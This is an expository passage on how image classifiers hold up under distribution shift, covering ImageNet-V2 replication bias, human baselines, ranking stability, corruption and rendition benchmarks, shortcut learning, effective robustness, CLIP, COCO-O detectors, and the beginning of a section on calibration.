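They explain the problem with coins. If you flip each coin in a large pile ten times and keep those that land heads every time, the kept coins will have the same results as two-headed coins. But most of them are ordinary coins that landed heads by chance, as another ten flips would show.

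The same thing happens with pictures. Suppose the Flickr candidates for a class consist of 100 clear pictures, each of which 90% of workers would select, and 900 unclear ones, each of which half would select. The old ImageNet pictures have already passed a vote, so suppose 900 of them are clear and 100 unclear. Ten workers then judge every picture, and we keep only the pictures that exactly eight of them select. A clear picture gets eight votes 19% of the time and an unclear one 4.4% of the time.

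| Pictures with eight votes out of ten | Clear | Unclear | True selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the old ImageNet pictures | 174 | 4 | 0.89 |
| From the Flickr candidates | 19 | 40 | 0.63 |

Every picture in the table has a measured frequency of 0.8, but replacing the old pictures with Flickr pictures that got the same number of votes produces a much harder set. Using more workers reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In a simple mathematical model that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, a set matched with ten workers behaves as if 29% of it came straight from the unfiltered candidates, and with 40 workers the share is still 9%.

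To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture in ImageNet-V2 and in a sample of the old set. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the old pictures and 73% for the new ones. With the new votes, the averages were 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new pictures were harder. Both averages were probably higher than before because the workers were better paid and had to have a good record, so the two experiments may not be comparable. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also reanalysed the original votes. When they matched pictures using only five of the ten workers, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts.

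They then estimated what accuracy would be if the new pictures had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Simple reweighting with the 40 votes cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Correcting for the noise that remains in the 40 votes cut it further, to 4.6 points by one method and 3.6 ± 1.5 by another.

Most of the drop therefore appears to come from harder pictures, the explanation Recht and colleagues preferred. But the correction weakens their argument against overfitting. The slope falls to 1.01 ± 0.09, so gains on the new pictures are no longer clearly larger than gains on the old ones. Even at the bottom of that range, a 10-point gain on the old pictures would still mean a gain of about 9 points on the new ones. The remaining 3.6 points of the drop may come from mild overfitting, other differences between the pictures, or differences between workers that the correction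 leaves out.

### People don't find the new pictures harder

Crowd workers might pass over a picture because nobody could name the object in it, or because they themselves don't know the class well. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five people who did know the classes. The five, who all co-wrote the paper, trained for about two months with pictures from the old validation set and a 400-page guide to the differences between classes. Each then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new pictures in shuffled order.

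Shankar and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched any valid label. To find the valid labels, three of the five people had earlier reviewed every prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 pictures.

| | Old pictures | New pictures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
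| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

No person's accuracy fell by as much as a percentage point on the new images, while the models that Shankar and colleagues tested lost about 5 to 8 points. Part of the original drop of 11 to 14 points therefore came from scoring against a single label. Even so, the error rate of FixRes, a strong model that had learned from a billion Instagram pictures before training on ImageNet, more than doubled, from 4.5% to 10.4%.

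With 1,000 pictures in each set, one person's drop has a sampling error of about 2 points either way, so a true loss of 2 points is possible. Persons A, B and C may have remembered some pictures, because they had helped decide which labels were valid. However, they did not look at the data for six months before training, and D and E, who had never seen the test pictures, also did about equally well on both sets.

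The result helps interpret the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found. Untrained workers select the new pictures less often, but trained people name them just as reliably as the old ones. The new pictures are therefore probably not much more ambiguous than the old ones. They seem to be harder mainly for those who know the classes less well, and the networks resembled the untrained workers in this way. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where knowing dog breeds doesn't help, the best person was over 99% accurate on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the old pictures and 89% on the new ones.

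### Rankings may carry over when scores don't

Hardt and his colleagues argue from results like these that models' absolute scores rarely replicate on other data, but their ranking usually does. They say researchers need the ranking to decide which new method to build on. If so, the 11-point drop on ImageNet-V2 matters little when judging whether ResNet was an advance on AlexNet.

ImageNet-V2 alone is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because its pictures, classes and labelling procedure were chosen to match ImageNet's. Other experiments moved further from ImageNet. For example, Kornblith and colleagues (2019) adapted 16 networks trained on ImageNet to other classification datasets, such as CIFAR-10. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the networks ranked in nearly the same order as before.

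In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) kept ImageNet's classes but took new pictures from LAION, a huge collection of web pictures with captions. They searched by caption alone and called the result LAIONet. Networks trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on it. Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to how ImageNet's pictures were selected. ImageNet's workers looked at each picture before accepting it, which favours typical, simple views of an object. Searching only the captions leaves less opportunity to select pictures that look typical. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that accuracy again fell while the ranking stayed stable.

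Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) departed furthest from ImageNet in *ImageNot*. Their dataset matches ImageNet's scale, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but differs in almost everything else. None of its classes, such as "cleats" and "batter", is in ImageNet. They chose the pictures for each class by using a text-only language model to find the web captions closest to the class's dictionary definition. Many of the labels are wrong because they relied on captions alone and no person checked them.

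Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to recent transformers and convolutional networks, on this new dataset from random weights. The designs made for ImageNet didn't train well with their old settings, so the team adjusted the same few settings for each design, with an equal tuning budget. The nine finished in the same order as on ImageNet, which would happen by chance once in 362,880 attempts. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets (roughly 85% against 57% on ImageNet, and 60% against 40% on ImageNot).

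ImageNet-V2 and LAIONet test trained models, whereas Kornblith and colleagues tested how well models adapt to new tasks, and ImageNot tests network designs trained from scratch. ImageNot is strong evidence that the major advances in network design work beyond ImageNet, but it doesn't show that a particular trained network will keep its rank on other images. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves defend benchmarks as a way to compare methods, not as a measure of how capable a model is.

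### How large does a lead have to be?

Salaudeen and Hardt compared nine landmark designs from a decade of research. The designs' accuracies on the original ImageNet span 28 points, with an average gap of 3.5 points between one design and the next. Researchers report far smaller gains for most new methods. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) looks at methods that typically improve on their predecessors by about 1 point. In a "benchmark lottery", such small leads come from luck or from the choice of test set.

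One study compared twelve self-supervised methods, which train a network on pictures without labels. All twelve used the ResNet-50 architecture, with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Their accuracy ranged from 66.5% to 75.1% on the original ImageNet validation pictures, and every method scored 13 to 15 points lower on ImageNet-V2.

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, but some methods changed places. Barlow Twins fell from fourth to seventh, though on ImageNet-V2 it scored only 0.2 points below the new fourth-place method. Only methods that had scored within about 1 point of each other on the old images switched order.

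Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that marginal improvements on ImageNet can mislead. Their ImageNet-V2 results support a more cautious conclusion, because a score on 10,000 pictures has a sampling error of nearly 1 point and so can't confirm or refute a lead of a few tenths of a point. The study's larger reversals came from sketches and other deliberately different pictures, where the correlation was only about 0.6.

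The top of the table from Recht and colleagues has the same pattern. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old images, but both scored 72.2% on the new ones. A 5-point lead on ImageNet is very likely to hold on similar photographs, but a half-point lead may not.

### Photographs from outside the web

Freiesleben and Zezulka approach the question as philosophers of science, with ideas from the theory of psychological tests. A person's score on an intelligence test supports a conclusion about general ability only with further assumptions, and they argue that the same holds for benchmarks. To get from a better ImageNet score to progress in image classification, one has to take three steps:

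- from the test pictures to new pictures produced by the same process
- from ImageNet to other classification benchmarks
- from a set of benchmarks to the task of classifying images in general

Freiesleben and Zezulka think the first step is well supported, though they still worry somewhat about reuse. The second step fails for absolute scores because accuracy changes too much from one dataset to another, but they accept it for rankings, so they mostly agree with Hardt on this point. The third step also has limits, such as ImageNet's single label per image and the leniency of top-5 scoring.

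However, the evidence they cite for the second step comes largely from pictures collected from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt chose six datasets that organisations had gathered for a practical purpose. They adapted 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% to each dataset, and tuned the training settings extensively.

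Across all 19 networks, those with higher ImageNet scores tended to do better on the new tasks, but much of that trend came from the weakest networks. The table covers only networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet. Its last column gives the improvement, on a scale of 0 to 100, that the fitted line predicts for an ImageNet score 10 points higher.

| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per 10 ImageNet points |
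|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Protein patterns in cells | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Satellite pictures | 0.05 | 0.0 |

These figures are rough because each line is based on fewer than 19 networks. A flat line can also mean that a task is too easy to separate good networks. This probably explains the flat line for satellite pictures, where most networks scored above 98%.

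It doesn't explain the eye-disease result, because there was still room to improve. That dataset came from a public competition, and the winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. Fang and colleagues gained about 0.03 just by varying the colours and geometry of the training pictures more. With that change, larger pictures and extra data, ResNet-50 reached 0.896. Switching to ResNet-152, which is better on ImageNet, didn't help, as it reached 0.890 with the same changes.

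Simon Kornblith worked on both this study and the one from 2019, and their results are compatible. All 12 datasets in the earlier study came from the web, often through keyword searches on Flickr and other sites, much like ImageNet. How networks rank on ImageNet is a good guide to how they rank on other datasets of that kind. For medical or scientific pictures, moving from AlexNet to networks such as VGG improved results, but later gains on ImageNet often brought little improvement.

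The disagreement with ImageNot is harder to resolve. Tuggener and colleagues, whom Fang and colleagues cite, trained 500 convolutional designs from scratch on another group of datasets, several of them from outside the web. They found that accuracy on those datasets correlated poorly with accuracy on ImageNet. They used their computing budget to train many designs instead of tuning each one carefully, while Salaudeen and Hardt tuned nine famous designs equally. Poor tuning may explain some of the difference in results, as may the choice of designs or the source of the images.

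## What happens to accuracy when the pictures change?

Networks lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the repeat of the validation set, even though its builders tried not to change anything. Other researchers have built test sets that deliberately change something, such as the weather, the style of the picture or the position of the object. The models normally get no extra training for the change.

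### Noise, blur, snow and JPEG

For *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) wrote programs that damage ImageNet's validation pictures in 15 ways. The damage includes three kinds of noise, four of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as pixelation and heavy JPEG compression. Each kind comes in five strengths, so the resulting dataset, ImageNet-C, has 75 damaged copies of every picture. The objects and labels stay the same, so a fall in accuracy comes from image quality alone.

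Let E(s, c) be a model's top-1 error on corruption c at strength s. The model's corruption error for c is

CE(c) = 100 × [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps corruptions that hide more of the object, such as fog, from dominating the result. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

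| Network | Error on undamaged pictures | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 made 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet on undamaged pictures, but about 77% as many on damaged ones. Among the types of damage, its improvement over AlexNet was largest for changes in brightness, where it made 57% as many mistakes, and smallest for frosted-glass blur, where it made 89% as many.

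Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error on uncorrupted images. If a corruption raises AlexNet's error to 80% and ResNet-50's to 62%, ResNet-50 is clearly better, with a corruption error of 77.5. But its error rose by 38.1 points, compared with 36.5 for AlexNet, so its relative score is 104. The real relative scores were similar. From AlexNet to ResNet, networks had become more accurate, but corruption still raised their error by at least as much.

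ImageNet-C has no hidden objects, shifts or rotations, as *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out. Hendrycks and Dietterich put small shifts and rotations into a companion set, ImageNet-P, which is used to measure how often a model's prediction changes between slightly different frames of the same picture.

They also asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions. Earlier studies had found that training on one type of blur doesn't prepare a network for other types, so a model trained on those 15 could score well and still fail on new ones.

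### Drawings, odd poses and other people's kitchens

Other test sets use new pictures instead of damaged ones.

| Test set | What it contains | Pictures | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures, toys and other renditions | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings without colour or texture | 50,889 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 7,500 | 200 |
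| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions | 18,574 | 113 |

ObjectNet comes closest to an experiment. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A chair might be lying on its back in a bedroom, for example. These instructions broke the usual link between an object and its pose, background and viewpoint. Networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

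ImageNet-A is harder to interpret because its images were selected using one network, ResNet-50. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet were close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A set built this way is extremely hard for one generation of networks, but later ones can improve on it quickly. The twelve self-supervised ResNet-50s that Ozbulak and colleagues tested scored between 1.1% and 3.3% on ImageNet-A.

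Wrong labels explain little of the drops on these sets. Using the same method as for ImageNet-A, Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 1.5% of ImageNet-R, 2.3% of ObjectNet and 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch is mislabeled. The true rates could be higher, but they would have to be far higher to explain a drop of 40 points.

Another test uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of the same household items in homes in different countries and at many levels of income. In 2019 Terrance DeVries and colleagues ran commercial recognition systems on it and found them roughly 10 points less accurate in the poorest homes than in the richest. Soap, for example, is a bar on a dish in some homes and a pump bottle in others, and the systems often labeled the bar as food. Megan Richards and colleagues later tested nearly 100 models on such photographs and found that the gap between regions had widened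 as models improved on ImageNet, because accuracy rose faster in regions where it was already high.

### Shortcuts

Photographs of cows usually contain grass. A network that treats grass as evidence of a cow will do well on most test pictures but badly on a cow on a beach. Researchers use the term shortcut learning for this reliance on a cue that goes with the label in the dataset but has no necessary connection to the object. A held-out test from the same source can't expose the shortcut, because the grass is in the test pictures too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that such cues are often simpler than the real ones, so the network learns them first and may neglect the rest.

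In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether texture is a shortcut of this kind. They used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, then asked people and networks to name the object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it about 22%.

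The team then repainted ImageNet's training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape about 81% of the time. It also classified many kinds of damaged pictures more accurately. This is good evidence that the reliance on texture comes from the training data and not from the design of convolutional networks.

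Later researchers dispute how strong the preference for texture is. In 2020, Katherine Hermann and colleagues found that much of it comes from data augmentation. Cropping training pictures at random increases the preference, while distorting their colours or blurring them reduces it. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues objected to the experiment because a forced choice between two cues shows which cue a network follows, but not how much it depends on either. They removed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. By that measure, networks trained on ImageNet relied mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and not on texture.

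The two results may be compatible. A network that recognises a cat from the outline of an ear and the pattern of its fur could choose "elephant" over "cat" for a cat-shaped image with an elephant's skin, yet still lose more accuracy when outlines are removed than when texture is. In both accounts the network uses the overall shape less than people do, and a rough sketch provides little else.

### Taking ordinary accuracy out of the comparison

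Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on shifted pictures, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Taori and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't credit a method with robustness when the method has only made the model more accurate everywhere.

They fitted a curve to 78 standard models, trained only on ImageNet-1k with no special attempt at robustness. The curve β gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted pictures from a model with a given ordinary accuracy. A model's effective robustness is what it achieves beyond that:

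ρ = (accuracy on shifted pictures) − β(accuracy on ordinary pictures)

For example, the model NoisyStudent learned from 300 million of Google's own pictures as well as ImageNet. At its ImageNet accuracy, a, the curve predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2. The actual drop was 7.5 points, so ρ = (a − 7.5) − (a − 8.6) = 1.1 points. NoisyStudent's lead over older models on ImageNet-V2 is much larger than 1.1 points, but the curve already predicts nearly all of that lead.

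A positive ρ isn't enough to make a method useful. Adversarial training trains a network on pictures altered slightly to fool it. On one test of neighbouring video frames, networks trained this way had an average ρ of 6.7 points. But the training lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the hardest frames than a ResNet-50 trained without it. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and a useful method has to improve it as well as ρ.

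### What made models more robust

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 used a method meant to increase robustness. These methods worked on artificial damage but mostly not on new photographs. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to the kind of damage in ImageNet-C had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. The correlation for resistance to adversarial attacks was −0.05. A good score on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on a new set of photographs.

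ImageNet-R is an exception. DeepAugment combined with AugMix, which distorts the training pictures heavily, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7. Perhaps these methods make a network rely less on fine texture, which matters more for paintings and sculptures than for another set of Flickr photographs.

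Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several kinds of new pictures, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million Google pictures as NoisyStudent had an effective robustness of −0.2.

Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from a half to a thirty-second of the full training set. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 stayed the same. Adding pictures from the same source raises accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 in the usual proportion. Getting above the curve probably requires data from other sources.

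### The straight line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how often accuracy on ordinary pictures predicts accuracy on shifted ones this well. They trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to transformers, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other.

They first rescaled both axes with the probit function, which turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If a shift lowers every model by half a unit on this scale, a model with 84.1% accuracy falls 15 points to 69.1%, while one with 97.7% falls about 4 points to 93.3%. Because the same shift can produce such different drops, the relative score for ImageNet-C, which subtracts raw percentages, can mislead.

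On these axes, the points for many shifts lay close to a straight line. R² measures how closely the line fits the points, and is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures from 2002–2013 | Pictures from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera-trap animals, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
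| Camera-trap animals, from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

The satellite and camera-trap data come from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose shifts arise in practical use. Changing a network's size or settings, stopping its training early or giving it less data usually moved it to another point on the line.

The camera-trap result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that ImageNet accuracy did little to predict accuracy on camera-trap pictures. Miller and colleagues compared accuracy on animals from known cameras with accuracy on animals from new ones, rather than starting from ImageNet accuracy. A developer with good test pictures from the task itself can therefore learn something that an ImageNet score doesn't provide.

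### Where the line fails

On another WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, the linear relationship doesn't hold. Models decide whether small patches of tissue contain a tumour, and the shifted test comes from a hospital that isn't in the training data and that stains and scans its tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the known hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

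The line is also of little use for comparing models with similar ImageNet accuracy. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared 3,000 transformers on eight shifted sets and concluded that ImageNet accuracy is not a very good guide to accuracy on those sets. Within each of their three groups, the models' ImageNet accuracies differed by only about 1.4 points on average, while accuracies on shifted sets differed by 3.8 points on average and by up to 11.85. Over so narrow a range of ImageNet accuracy, one would expect a weak correlation even if a line fits well over a range of 30 points. But developers usually choose between models within a point or two of each other, so the warning still applies to them.

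In the study by Ozbulak and colleagues, DINO ranked first of the twelve self-supervised networks on ImageNet with 75.1% accuracy, and MoCo ranked third with 74.4%. On ImageNet-Sketch, MoCo ranked first with 26.1% and DINO ranked eighth with 19.2%.

### When higher accuracy goes with lower

Sanyal and colleagues found conditions under which the line slopes downwards, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. In one experiment they coloured handwritten digits so that the colour partly predicted the label, then gave some training pictures wrong labels. They trained each network until it had memorised every training label, then tested it on digits where colour was less informative. The two accuracies rose together when few training labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, accuracy on the shifted digits fell as ordinary accuracy rose.

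They repeated this with over 400 networks on satellite pictures, choosing the training data so that each picture's region of the world was correlated with its label.

| Training data and training | Ordinary and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Misleading regions, correct labels, fully memorised | Rise together |
| Misleading regions, noisy labels, fully memorised | Move in opposite directions |
| Misleading regions, noisy labels, not fully memorised | Rise together, less closely |

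So misleading cues alone didn't reverse the line. It took wrong labels as well, and networks that had memorised them.

This can happen because, to memorise a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the class. Suppose a correctly classified picture has a score of 10, where any score above 0 is right, and the network also gives a weight of 1 to each of several irrelevant details. On ordinary pictures these details roughly cancel out. A shift then lowers the value of each detail by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 details, the average score falls to 5 and about 6% of these pictures are misclassified. With 40, the average falls to −10 and about 94% are misclassified. In a simple linear version of the problem, more training data raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data, because more data with the same rate of labelling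 errors means more wrong labels to memorise.

This probably doesn't happen on ImageNet. The satellite experiment used a noise level of 50%, while about 12% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 also still rises with accuracy on ImageNet. The risk seems greater for a small organisation that collects its own labels cheaply, from a few places, and trains until the training error is zero.

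### CLIP's jump above the line

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a whippet", and picks the closest match. It needs no ImageNet training pictures. Alec Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet.

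| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The straight-line fit that Recht and colleagues published for ImageNet-V2 predicts 1.11 × 76.2 − 20.2 = 64.4% for a model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-101 scores almost exactly that. CLIP scores 5.7 points above the prediction, and this difference, its effective robustness, is several times the gains that Taori and colleagues had found on ImageNet-V2. CLIP's lead over ResNet-101 is far larger on the other test sets.

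When the OpenAI team fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, but its average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. The gain was apparently specific to ImageNet's pictures.

CLIP differed from earlier networks in its captions, its training method and its data, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made it more robust. To separate them, Alex Fang and colleagues in 2022 recovered the original Flickr text for over 460,000 of ImageNet's training pictures and trained a CLIP-style model on those pairs. The resulting model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. They also trained a network on a large set of web pictures without the captions, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet's labels, and it was about as robust as a CLIP model trained on the same pictures. CLIP's robustness seems to have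 come from the variety of its training data, though the captions made it possible to use so much varied data.

These test sets may not be a shift for CLIP at all. Drawings and sculptures are new to a network trained mostly on photographs, but CLIP's training images came from the web, which is full of both. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the pictures most similar to the test sets from a web collection and trained CLIP on the rest. It lost little accuracy, so near-copies don't explain the result. In a later study they removed whole styles instead, and a CLIP model trained only on photographs did much worse on renditions.

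CLIP's scores are therefore real, and useful to anyone whose pictures resemble something on the web, but they are weaker evidence that the model can handle kinds of pictures that were not in its training data. The curve of Taori and colleagues depends on the assumption that every model was trained on ImageNet, and effective robustness is much less meaningful when nobody knows what a model was trained on.

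### Current models on the old shifts

Recent models have closed most of the gap on several of these sets. *Perception Encoder* reports that its largest model, which works like CLIP, scores about 93% on ImageNet-A and 88% on ObjectNet, compared with 85% on ImageNet. These figures aren't directly comparable, since a model chooses among 200 classes in ImageNet-A and 1,000 in ImageNet. But ImageNet-A, on which a ResNet-50 scored close to zero, is no longer a hard test for such a model.

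A small 2026 comparison by Volkov and colleagues uses corrected labels. While relabelling ImageNet's validation set, they marked toys, drawings and other renditions, and found 410 pictures in which a rendition was the only labelled object.

| Model | All pictures with one label | Renditions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.5 | 87.3 | −4.2 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.7 | 85.9 | −3.8 |
| DINOv3 | 89.0 | 81.7 | −7.3 |
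| EfficientNetV2 | 88.8 | 79.0 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 75.6 | −2.3 |

With 410 pictures, each score has a sampling error of about 3 to 4 points either way, so GPT-5.4's drop could be chance. DINOv3 and EfficientNetV2 clearly lose more. Volkov and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps with stylised pictures, but if Fang's team is right, the variety of the training pictures would explain the difference equally well. The test is also milder than ImageNet-R, because workers had accepted these toys and drawings as examples of their classes and the training set presumably contains similar ones.

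### Detectors in the snow

COCO has similar tests. COCO-C applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to COCO's pictures, much like ImageNet-C. In *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that average precision falls by a relative 49.8% on COCO-C, but they argue that artificial damage can't change an object's pose or shape. They built COCO-O from 6,782 new pictures, found by searching the web for phrases such as "cartoon + dog + car", and labelled them with COCO's 80 classes.

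Faster R-CNN, a standard detector from 2015, has an AP of 37.4 on COCO. It scored as follows on the six kinds of picture in COCO-O.

| Kind of picture | AP | Share of COCO AP lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, snow and fog | 25.1 | 33% |
| Paintings | 23.3 | 38% |
| Handmade objects, such as origami | 16.3 | 56% |
| Cartoons | 13.9 | 63% |
| Tattoos | 10.1 | 73% |
| Sketches | 9.8 | 74% |

The average is 16.4, a relative fall of 56% (55.7% in the paper's text). This figure depends heavily on which six kinds of picture are included. Few people need a detector to work on tattoos, but a driver-assistance system has to work in snow, where accuracy fell by a third. The loss in snow has several causes, because snow covers parts of objects as well as changing how they look.

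Mao and colleagues tested more than 100 detectors and measured effective robustness much as Taori and colleagues had. They fitted a line to 11 classic detectors, which predicts that a detector's score on COCO-O will be 45% of its COCO score. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and predicted scores, so ρ = (AP on COCO-O) − 0.45 × (AP on COCO).

| Detector | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
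|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 64.2 | 57.8 | +28.9 |
| GLIP-L | 51.4 | 48.0 | +24.9 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 48.5 | +20.2 |
| ViTDet-H | 58.7 | 34.3 | +7.9 |
| YOLOX-X | 51.1 | 30.3 | +7.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 16.4 | −0.4 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 18.5 | −1.5 |
| DETR | 42.0 | 17.1 | −1.8 |

The top three all used large amounts of extra training data. GLIP-L learned to match objects with phrases in captions, so it resembles CLIP. ViTDet-H did best by this measure among detectors that used only ImageNet-1k and COCO.

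Some of these values are probably too high. The line was fitted to classic detectors with much lower COCO scores than the best detectors here, so it is a guess for the highest scores, and most of the strong detectors lie above it. Comparing detectors with similar COCO scores doesn't depend on the line. GLIP-L and YOLOX-X are 0.3 points apart on COCO but 17.7 points apart on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues warn that the leading detectors, like CLIP, may have seen cartoons and sketches in training.

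DETR and Deformable DETR belong to a family of detectors that use a transformer to predict all the boxes at once, without non-maximum suppression. Mao and colleagues suspect that where these detectors learn to look depends too much on the training pictures. If so, better features can make up for it. H-Deformable-DETR, from the same family but with a stronger main network and extra data, scored 41.4 on COCO-O, over 15 points above the line.

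The main network, which turns pixels into features, mattered more than the parts that combine features and draw boxes. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 with a small transformer raised its COCO-O score from 16.4 to 24.9. Starting from ImageNet weights instead of random ones raised the score by only 0.3. Geirhos and colleagues had repainted training pictures in other styles to make networks rely less on texture. Doing the same here raised the COCO-O score to 20.4 but lowered the COCO score by 0.7 points, so a developer who compared only COCO scores would have rejected the repainted version.

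## Can a classifier's confidence be trusted?

Measuring how far a classifier's accuracy has dropped on new pictures requires labelling some of them. Users can see the classifier's confidence without labels. This is the largest of the probabilities that softmax gives to the 1,000 classes. If confidence fell in step with accuracy, a hospital could pass low-confidence scans to a doctor, and a car could rely more on its other sensors when its camera's network had low confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses both examples to argue that a network's confidence should match its chance of being right.

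A classifier that meets this demand is calibrated. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. With y for the label, ŷ for the predicted class and p̂ for the confidence, the condition is

P(ŷ = y | p̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

How often a network is right at a given level of confidence depends on where the pictures come from. A network can therefore be calibrated on ImageNet's validation pictures but badly overconfident on photographs taken in fog.

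### Measuring the gap

Hardly any two pictures get exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (pictures in group / all pictures) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose 100 pictures fall into two groups.

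| Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
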